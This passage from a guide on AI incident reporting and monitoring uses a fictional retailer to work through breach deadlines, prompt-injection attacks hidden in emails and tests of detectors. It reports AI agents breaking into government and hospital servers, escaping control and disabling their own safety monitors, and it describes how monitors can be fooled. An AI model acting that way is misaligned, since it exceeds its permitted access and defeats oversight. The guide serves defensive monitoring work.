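A reporting deadline can also depend on when another organisation learns of an incident. A supplier that handles personal data for Pellworth must report a breach to Pellworth without undue delay, and Pellworth's own 72 hours normally start when Pellworth learns of the breach. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider's deadline may run from the time the deployer becomes aware of a serious incident. If Pellworth waited ten days to tell the supplier of its applicant-ranking program about such an incident, the supplier could have only five of its 15 days left.

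Pellworth should record all these times and work to the earliest start that a regulator could reasonably choose.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | The company that decides why and how to use the data | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible; people at high risk without undue delay | Data-protection authority; people at high risk | In force since 2018 |
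| NIS2 directive, Article 23 | "Essential" and "important" organisations in listed sectors | Incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours; fuller notice in 72 hours; final report a month after that notice | National cyber response team or authority | In force through national laws, which were due in October 2024 and late in several countries |
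| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice, Safety and Security chapter | Developers that have signed it | Serious incident involving the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cyber security breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | As under Article 55 | Voluntary, in use since August 2025 |
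| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Formally in force, but probably without effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
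| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

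In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting a breach from 72 hours to 96, and requiring reports only for breaches likely to put people at high risk. This proposal is separate from the AI Omnibus. Pellworth should plan for 72 hours unless legislators adopt the change.

After the first report, signatories to the code of practice update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved. They send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

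SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require actual harm: death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An incident in which an agent breaks into another company's server and copies its files may not fit any of the four.

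It is also unclear when New York's deadline starts. The governor's summary counts 72 hours from when a developer determines that an incident occurred. Under the bill the legislature first passed, the period also started when a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Developers would be wise to plan for the earlier start.

### An exposure of 3,000 customers' data

Pellworth runs its European business from the Netherlands. A developer there gives the customer-service agent a tool for telling customers when their parcel will arrive. The tool returns the names, addresses and delivery times of all 50 customers on the delivery round, and the agent has to pick out the right customer's entry.

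One Sunday night, somebody uses hidden text in emails to obtain 60 complete rounds. Each round has 50 customers, and no customer appears in more than one round, so the total is 3,000 people.

| Time | Hours from confirmation | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:10 | −2.3 | **First alert.** The model reviewer flags one reply |
| Monday 09:25 | −2.1 | The analyst opens the alert and removes the delivery tool |
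| Monday 11:30 | 0 | **Confirmation.** The mail log shows that the reply went out, and the order database shows that the 50 customers are real |
| Monday 15:00 | 3.5 | A search of the traces finds 42 such replies, covering 2,100 customers |
| Tuesday 14:00 | 26.5 | Lawyers conclude that the risk is high, because a thief could pose as the courier |
| Wednesday 10:00 | 46.5 | **Initial notice** to the Dutch Data Protection Authority: at least 2,100 customers |
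| Wednesday 16:00 | 52.5 | Pellworth warns the 2,100 customers |
| Thursday 09:10 | 69.7 | Deadline if the alert started the clock |
| Thursday 11:30 | 72 | Deadline if confirmation started the clock |
| Friday 15:00 | 99.5 | **Correction.** The mail log contains 18 more replies, whose traces the software had failed to save. Pellworth reports the new total of 3,000 and warns the other 900 customers |

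Wednesday's notice meets the deadline whichever start time the authority chooses. If Pellworth had waited for the final number, it would have reported 27.5 hours late and left 2,100 people without a warning in the meantime. The GDPR lets companies provide information in stages, so Friday's correction is a normal follow-up, especially as the first notice said "at least" and stated that staff were still checking the mail log.

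Pellworth could still face criticism for waiting until Wednesday. The GDPR requires notice without undue delay, with 72 hours as the outer limit. The company knew about 2,100 customers by Monday afternoon, so it would have to explain why it waited another 43 hours. A short notice on Monday evening would have been better.

The other rules in the table probably don't apply. Household goods are not a listed sector under NIS2, and the agent is neither a high-risk system nor a frontier model. If Pellworth let other sellers trade on its website, it could count as an online marketplace under NIS2. It would then have to send an early warning by 11:30 on Tuesday if the incident was significant. If Pellworth had no base in the EU, it might have to notify the authority in every EU country where affected customers live.

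### An incident at a frontier developer

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU code and is reviewing old training runs. At 09:00 on 1 March 2027 it confirms that an experimental agent broke into a German hospital's booking server two weeks earlier and switched off one of the developer's monitors. Nobody was hurt.

| Report | Due | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 4 March, 09:00 | It is a critical safety incident |
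| EU AI Office, under the code | 6 March | It is a serious cyber security breach, and the code covers an experimental model |
| California | 16 March | It is a critical safety incident |

Pellworth had to establish whose data had left the company, but the developer has the harder job of deciding what kind of incident it has. If no one was injured, the two American reporting duties depend on whether switching off the monitor was deceptive and whether it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about both questions, and the New York deadline gives them three days to decide. Such cases already occur. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

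All three reports go to government offices, and none of these rules requires the developer to tell the hospital. But the hospital has to fix the vulnerability and replace any stolen passwords. It may also have to file its own report under the GDPR, and the time limit for that might not start until it hears from the developer. The developer should therefore call the hospital first.

### The Medicare portal

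In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental agent to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published statistics. When it couldn't find the answer, it broke into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages, released on 23 November. The times in this table are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

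| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 04:00 to 05:00 | The agent enters the portal; in the United States it is still 18 June |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a review of old training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for tips from the public |
| 11 September, 14:12 | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
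| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Office of Cyber Security hear of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

OpenAI emailed the agency 83 days after the break-in, whether both dates are in American or Australian time. The usual figure of 84 days, given for instance in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, combines an American date for the break-in with an Australian date for the email. OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect the breach for up to 54 days, and after discovering it, OpenAI took at least 29 more days to report it.

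Those 29 days are longer than any fixed deadline for a first report in the table of duties. But probably none of those duties applied. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so SB 53 would have required a report only under its fourth category. The RAISE Act wasn't in force. The code of practice might have covered the breach, but the model was for internal use and the damage was outside the EU. The Australian government is examining which notification duties AI companies have in Australia, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*.

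The government was also slow. The email went unread for 35.5 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it received hoaxes. OpenAI had also described the problem as a "security vulnerability", which may help explain why staff first spent four days checking that the flaw existed. A phone call to the agency's security team that began "our agent broke into your server on 19 June" would probably have been faster.

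### Early notice and accuracy

Waiting does not always make a report more accurate, though that is the usual argument for it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had at least four weeks and still had to change its account on an important point.

| OpenAI's account | What the agent obtained | Credentials | Patient records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, 10 September | Parts of program files and settings, and a list of files; it also wrote a small test file | No evidence of access | No evidence of access |
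| Press statement, 24 September | Material including aggregate statistics and internal file names | Not mentioned | No evidence of access |
| Apology, 28 September | Internal files and aggregate statistics; it also ran commands and wrote files | Retrieved | No evidence of access |

The press statement appeared in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The apology is OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

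The change about credentials matters because a stolen credential may still work after engineers have fixed the original vulnerability. The first version had already spread by the time it was changed. On 18 September, a written briefing for Gallagher repeated that there was no evidence of access to credentials.

The government's first public account needed correcting too. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agents' activity on three other government websites as "entirely normal" and said it involved only public information. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's later statement, which is less reassuring. Agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a Victorian health reporting system, and OpenAI couldn't say how much of the data should have been accessible. Agents had also tried and failed to bypass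 access controls at the national health statistics institute.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that he promised immediate notices with regular updates and that he supported mandatory reporting.

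The good reasons to delay reporting an incident apply mainly to public announcements. Publishing details of a flaw before its owner has fixed it helps attackers, and a wrong number can frighten people who were never at risk. OpenAI's reporting framework, published on 16 September, puts incidents that affect another organisation on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, though the company intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible. A private message to Services Australia in August would have carried little of the risk of a public announcement, and the agency could have started searching its logs a month earlier.

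If Pellworth sent the authority an early private notice for every alert, about 20 of its 28 daily notices would be false, and the authority would soon stop reading them closely. So Pellworth should confirm that an incident is real before reporting it, but shouldn't wait to learn its full size.

It should also be careful with the phrase "no evidence", which can mean that investigators searched thoroughly or that they haven't looked yet. A better notice would separate what staff have confirmed, what they have ruled out and from which records, and what they still have to check. For the delivery rounds, Pellworth could write, "We have searched the saved traces but have not finished comparing them with the mail log." If a later notice changes a fact, it should go to everyone who received the earlier one and identify the change in its first line.

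### California's suit and the number of incidents

In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

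The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, while assuring the public that its experiments were under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation, answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

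OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither claim requires the state to prove that OpenAI missed a reporting deadline. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

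In the complaint, the California Department of Justice says OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 cases in which its agents escaped its control in tests. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK points out that the figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is also hard to interpret without a definition of "lost control". Bonta counts the Hugging Face attack as one incident, although about 700 agents took part.

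OpenAI's retrospective review covered "billions" of runs. If the 80 cases all came from those runs, the rate would be at most about one in 25 million. Even at that rate, a developer that runs agents billions of times will have dozens of incidents. The count includes only the cases OpenAI has found, and it may rise because OpenAI is still reviewing tests going back to November 2025. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

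The two sides also describe OpenAI's awareness differently. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI claims it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes the alert of 27 June, when responders found agents using a shared server as a route into the network. If that counts as awareness, OpenAI knew roughly three weeks earlier than it claims. The alert logs and tickets from those weeks would be the best evidence of what its staff understood at the time.

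## Testing the monitoring and protecting it from failure

Pellworth discovered 18 of its leaked replies late because its software had never saved their traces. Staff noticed the gap only because a real incident made them compare the saved traces with the mail log. A team can look for such faults earlier by sending harmless simulated attacks through its own systems and following each one to the end.

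### Planted events

At Pellworth, a tester emails the customer-service agent from a fictitious customer's account, with white text that asks for a $180 refund. The order is one the team created for the test, and the refund would go to a card that Pellworth owns. The agent obeys such text about a quarter of the time, so the tester needs about four emails for each refund request. The team then checks four things:

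1. Did the trace record the email and the refund request?
2. Did a detector flag the session?
3. Did an analyst read the alert and reach the right conclusion?
4. Did somebody stop the refund within the hour for which Pellworth holds it?

The test has to start with the email, because placing a ready-made alert in the analysts' queue tests only the analysts. It also has to continue past the alert, because at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, the run continued even after the tool raised an alert and responders found the cause.

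Analysts shouldn't know which alerts come from tests. One manager keeps a list of the tests, and an analyst who is about to switch off refunds for every customer can phone that manager first to check whether the alert is real. The detectors must treat the test account like any other, since an attacker who learned of an exemption could use it.

A full test every hour would nearly double the analysts' 28 daily alerts. Pellworth could instead plant ten full tests a week and run a smaller automatic test every hour. In the hourly test, software would check that the alert appeared and then remove it. This provides little information about recall, but it would reveal within an hour that a detector had stopped working. OpenAI is adding similar automated probes to its research systems because production environments change quickly and a control that worked last month may no longer work.

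### The share of attacks stopped

Suppose the tests show that Pellworth records 95% of activity, flags 81% of the attacks in those records and handles 80% of the resulting alerts in time. The share of attacks it stops is

0.95 × 0.81 × 0.80 = 0.616, or about 62%

Of ten attacks a day, Pellworth would stop about six. On average, 0.5 would leave no record, 1.8 would go unflagged and 1.5 would raise an alert that nobody handled in time.

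| Improvement | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| Record all activity | 65% |
| Flag every recorded attack | 76% |
| Handle every alert in time | 77% |

Faster handling helps the most, though only slightly more than better detection. It is also the safer investment, because raising recall usually brings more false alerts. If a lower threshold raised recall to 90% but the extra alerts cut on-time handling to 70%, Pellworth would stop only 60% of attacks.

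An average response rate can hide a weak point. Suppose two-thirds of alerts arrive while analysts are at their desks, and they handle 95% of these in time. The rest arrive at night, when they handle only 50% in time. The average is 80%, but an attacker who works only at night has a 38% chance of being stopped. Adding a night shift would probably help more than improving the classifier.

The missing 5% of records may also have a pattern. If they all come from the website's chat assistant, every attack there may go unnoticed, and investigators will have no records to read afterwards.

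### The uncertainty in 50 trials

Suppose Pellworth tests its detectors on 50 recorded attacks and they flag 45. The estimated recall is 90%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 78% to 97%. Its ends are the values of the true recall *p* at which a result this high or this low would be unlikely:

P(45 or more detections) = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.78

P(45 or fewer detections) = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.97

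The result is therefore consistent with the 81% in the earlier calculation. If the other two rates stay the same, Pellworth might be stopping between 59% and 73% of attacks.

With 450 detections in 500 trials, the interval narrows to about 87–92%. At ten live tests a week, 500 trials would take almost a year, and the detectors would change in the meantime. Pellworth can run hundreds of attacks through a copy of its detectors in an afternoon and reserve the live tests for checking recording and response, which it can't check on a copy.

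These intervals account only for chance, and they assume that the test attacks are a random sample of the attacks Pellworth will face, which is rarely true.

### Known attacks and new ones

Suppose the 50 attacks include ten examples of each of five types, and the team used four of the types to tune its detectors. The detectors catch all 40 examples of those four types and five of the ten examples of the fifth. Overall recall is 90%, but the best estimate of recall for a new type of attack is 50%, with an interval of about 19% to 81%.

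Fomin (2026) measured a similar drop in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using classifiers trained on 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless text. In the usual kind of test, where training and test samples come from the same datasets, one classifier scored a random attack higher than a random harmless text 99.6% of the time. The figure fell to 91.2% when the classifier was tested on a dataset left out of its training. Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier can get the right answer by recognising a dataset's format.

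In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) found much larger differences among fifteen released prompt injection detectors. With thresholds that gave 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in BIPIA, a public collection of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code answers, but 2% of those in AgentDojo, which simulates agents that use tools. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs.

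Training a detector on an attack's wording didn't help either. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks in another collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside the results of a simulated shop's tools, PIGuard caught 52% of those in its training data and 56% of the others. Liu used fixed attacks, so attackers who adapt to a detector would probably evade it more often.

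A long period without known failures is also weak evidence that monitoring works. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that OpenAI saw no major safeguard failures in the weeks after it restored limited access to its long-running agent. But OpenAI would not have counted a new kind of failure that the monitor missed unless a person noticed it.

Pellworth should report recall separately for each type of attack. It should also ask an outside tester to write new types of attack after the team has finalized the detectors' settings. Once the team uses those attacks for tuning, it needs new ones for the next test.

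### Four performance measures

Managers can't read traces every week, so they usually follow a few numbers. In a review of monitoring for deployed AI systems, NIST (2026) notes that the field has no standard metrics, which can produce misleading figures. The four measures here are common in security work, and each can improve while protection gets worse.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
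|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first harmful action to the first alert | The team stops finding the slowest cases |
| Time to contain | From the first alert to the end of the harmful activity | Staff record an attack as contained while it continues in other sessions |
| Alerts per analyst | Alerts in a shift, divided by the analysts on duty | The team raises a threshold, or a log source fails |
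| Share of systems covered | AI systems with working monitoring, divided by all known AI systems | The uncovered system is the most dangerous one, or isn't on the list |

Suppose Pellworth detects eight attacks after ten minutes each, and a monthly check of refunds happens to find two more after five days each. The average time to detect is about 24 hours. If somebody cancels the monthly check, the average falls to ten minutes because the two slow attacks go undetected and are no longer counted.

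Reducing alerts can have the same effect. If the team halves its alerts by raising a threshold, recall might fall from 81% to 60%. Even if the lighter workload let analysts handle 95% of alerts in time, the share of attacks stopped would fall from 62% to 54%.

Coverage depends on which systems the team counts. Pellworth could monitor 13 of its 14 AI applications, or 93%, and leave out the one that pays refunds. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had been monitoring its models' reasoning mainly in internal coding work and much less in research. It now aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools.

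Dehghantanha and Sajad Homayoun propose seven measures that a team can compute from traces, including time to contain and an unsafe action rate. The unsafe action rate can mislead too, because it leaves out any action missing from the trace. Pellworth should therefore show the results of planted events beside all of these numbers, and give the slowest case as well as the average. For coverage, it could also report the share of refunds and outgoing replies that passed through working monitoring.

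### How monitoring breaks down

Thresholds and baselines go out of date. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set the threshold of each of three detectors to give 1% false positives on ordinary prompts, then kept it fixed while the type of attack changed. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. On average, the detectors rated the missed attacks safe with at least 99% confidence, so Pellworth couldn't catch them by sending borderline cases to an analyst.

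A routine accuracy check might not reveal that a detector is missing attacks. One such check is the calibration error, which measures how far a detector's scores are from the true share of attacks among inputs with similar scores. One detector had an error of only 0.06 over all inputs but 0.91 on the attacks alone. With only 10 attacks among 100,000 sessions, scoring every attack as certainly safe would add at most 0.0001 to Pellworth's overall error. Many of the attacks in this test asked for things like a translated or encoded answer, so the miss rates may not apply to refund fraud. The team should still check its thresholds against fresh attacks every month and after every change of model.

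Shared credentials make logs less useful. In OpenAI's research environment, many workloads used the same credential for the package server, and agents used it to build their message board without having to exploit any flaw. If Pellworth's email agent, website assistant and telephone program share one credential for the order tool, the tool's log can't show which of them made a suspicious lookup. Revoking the credential would also stop all three.

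Pellworth has to decide in advance what happens when the detector fails. If staff handle all refunds by hand during a two-hour outage, the extra work costs about $1,250. If the agent keeps paying refunds without checks, the expected loss is at most a few hundred dollars, because about one attack occurs in an ordinary two-hour period. But an attacker who caused or noticed the outage could take about $6,000 at the rate assumed for the 30-minute rule. Pellworth could let lookups continue, hold refunds for the first hour and then send them to staff.

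Several detectors can also fail at the same time. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks independently, 1% of attacks get past both. If both read from a trace store that loses 5% of sessions, about 6% get past both, and a third detector reading from the same store would barely help. The order database and the payment system are better sources for an extra check because they don't depend on the traces.

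The text in a trace can mislead the people and models that review it. Pellworth can measure the effect on its model reviewer by having it review the same 50 harmful sessions twice, once with an added claim that the session is an approved test. If the reviewer flags 46 sessions without the claim and 31 with it, the claim is causing it to miss harmful sessions. The team should repeat the test whenever it edits the reviewer's instructions, since Fomin found that a model judge's accuracy varied with the wording of its prompt.

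### Keeping monitoring out of the agent's control

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during coding work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Agents had also launched software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Whatever the cause, a company can protect its monitoring with ordinary security controls, most of which also help against careless employees and outside attackers.

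**Separate permissions.** Pellworth's agent needs permission to add records to the trace store, but not to change or delete them or to see the detectors' settings. Neither the engineers who deploy the agent nor any coding agent they use should be able to change those settings alone. The monitoring tools' own credentials should be stored where the monitored systems can't reach them. In July, OpenAI's agents read such credentials, among other secrets.

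**Change approval.** Somebody outside the agent's development team should approve every change to thresholds, exemptions, logging settings and the reviewer's instructions. The approver has to read the change itself, because a summary from the person or agent who made it may leave something out. Planting a test event after each change shows whether the monitoring still works. If a faulty monitor blocks every refund overnight, one person may need to switch it off alone, but the system should notify a second person at once and turn the monitor back on after a few hours.

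**An alarm when expected records stop.** A detector raises no alerts when nothing is wrong, but also when no records reach it. Suppose Pellworth's agent handles an average of ten sessions a minute at night. If sessions arrive independently, the chance of a minute with none is e^(−10), or about 0.005%. An alarm that goes off after one minute without sessions would be false about once in 46 eight-hour nights, and waiting for two such minutes in a row would practically eliminate false alarms. The alarm has to run on a separate system, or the fault that stops the records may stop the alarm too.

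It won't catch the loss of a few sessions, so software should also compare the number of emails the mail server delivers to the agent with the number of sessions in the trace store. Pellworth could also have the payment system refuse any refund request whose session isn't in the trace store. That would prevent an agent launched without monitoring from paying anyone. A fault in the trace store would also stop refunds, so staff would need a way to pay urgent ones by hand.

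### Choosing or building a tool

Participants in NIST workshops in 2025 complained that they knew of no independently vetted monitoring tools, and one asked whether anybody had assessed the commercial ones. They also said it was often unclear what to do when a tool found an anomaly. Researchers have since tested more detectors, but Liu's results suggest that buyers can't rely on published scores alone.

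Before any trial, Pellworth can reject tools that fail on these points:

- The tool must read the records that matter, including the text of emails and the arguments of tool calls, and export them in a format that other products can use.
- Each alert must link to the records that caused it, so that an analyst can check it.
- The supplier must explain where customer data goes, how long it stays there and whether anyone trains models on it.
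- The tool must work with limited permissions. A product that only reads traces shouldn't need to make payments.
- Pellworth must be able to choose what happens when the tool fails, and must get an alarm when it does.
- The supplier must announce changes to its model or thresholds and let customers delay them.
- The full cost, including the analysts' time, must be affordable.

Pellworth should write its own refund rules, because they depend on its order database and take a developer only a few days. Trace stores and injection classifiers take much more work to build and maintain, and many companies need them, so it makes more sense to buy them or adapt open-source software. Any tool Pellworth builds should go through the same trial as the others.

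### A trial on Pellworth's own traffic

Public benchmarks are more useful for ruling tools out than for choosing the best one. In Liu's tests, detectors that raised many false alarms in AgentDojo usually also raised many in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. One detector flagged about 1% of ordinary emails but 67% of harmless tool results in τ-bench. Another classified a simple notice of a password update as an attack, with complete confidence.

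The detectors' ranking by attacks caught was much less consistent across datasets. One detector caught 72% of injections in AgentDojo and 15% in τ-bench. The best detector in both simulations, from Horizon-Labs, was trained on inputs like an agent's, but it caught only 38% of the injections in BIPIA. Pellworth would therefore learn more by testing detectors on its own emails and tool results than on any of these collections.

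It could run the trial in five steps:

1. Collect 20,000 past sessions, including some from nights and sale days. About two will contain undetected attacks, too few to affect the false-positive rate. The candidates run on Pellworth's own computers, so the customers' text stays there.
2. Use half of the sessions to set every candidate's threshold at a 1% false-positive rate, then leave the thresholds alone.
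3. Write 200 attacks of known types and have an outside tester write 200 of new types. Use only attacks that worked on a test copy of the agent, and don't show them to the suppliers.
4. Run every candidate, along with Pellworth's existing rules, on the other 10,000 sessions and all 400 attacks.
5. Let the best candidates read live traffic for two weeks without blocking anything. Analysts time how long each alert takes to judge, and engineers disconnect each tool once to check that an alarm goes off.

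Some attacks should be in documents and tool results instead of emails. Liu found that these couldn't be labeled reliably by searching for the attack's text, because software may reformat it. Liu instead ran each tool call with and without the attack and labeled the result as injected if the outputs differed.

Equal false-positive rates make the comparison fair, since any detector can catch more attacks by flagging more sessions. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also recommends a fixed, low rate because harmless prompts often make up most of real traffic. The trial's 1% rate suits a first-stage detector at Pellworth, where a second stage would still have to filter about 1,000 alerts a day.

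Setting the thresholds on separate sessions avoids a bias that both Liu and *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) acknowledge in their own comparisons. Both papers set some thresholds on the same data they used to measure performance, which makes the results look slightly better than they would in use. *Gate AI* evaluates a detector that its authors' company developed, so its scores are less useful to a buyer than its methods. It marks any dataset with fewer than 200 samples as small and doesn't claim a win when a competitor's score falls within its own margin of error.

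The trial might produce these invented results:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Existing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless sessions flagged, of 10,000 | 104 | 97 | 20 |
| Known types of attack caught, of 200 | 184 (92%) | 176 (88%) | 80 (40%) |
| New types caught, of 200 | 104 (52%) | 156 (78%) | 76 (38%) |
| Typical time to judge an alert | 11 minutes | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |

Candidate B's 26-point lead on new attacks is almost certainly not due to chance, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 17 to 35 points. Candidate A's four-point lead on known attacks could easily be chance. The existing rules caught nearly the same share of known and new attacks because they check the refund and ignore the wording of the email. Pellworth should keep those rules and add candidate B.

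The contract should let Pellworth repeat the trial before accepting each new version. Pellworth should also keep the 10,000 harmless sessions for as long as its privacy rules permit, and replace them when its products, policies or customers' habits change.
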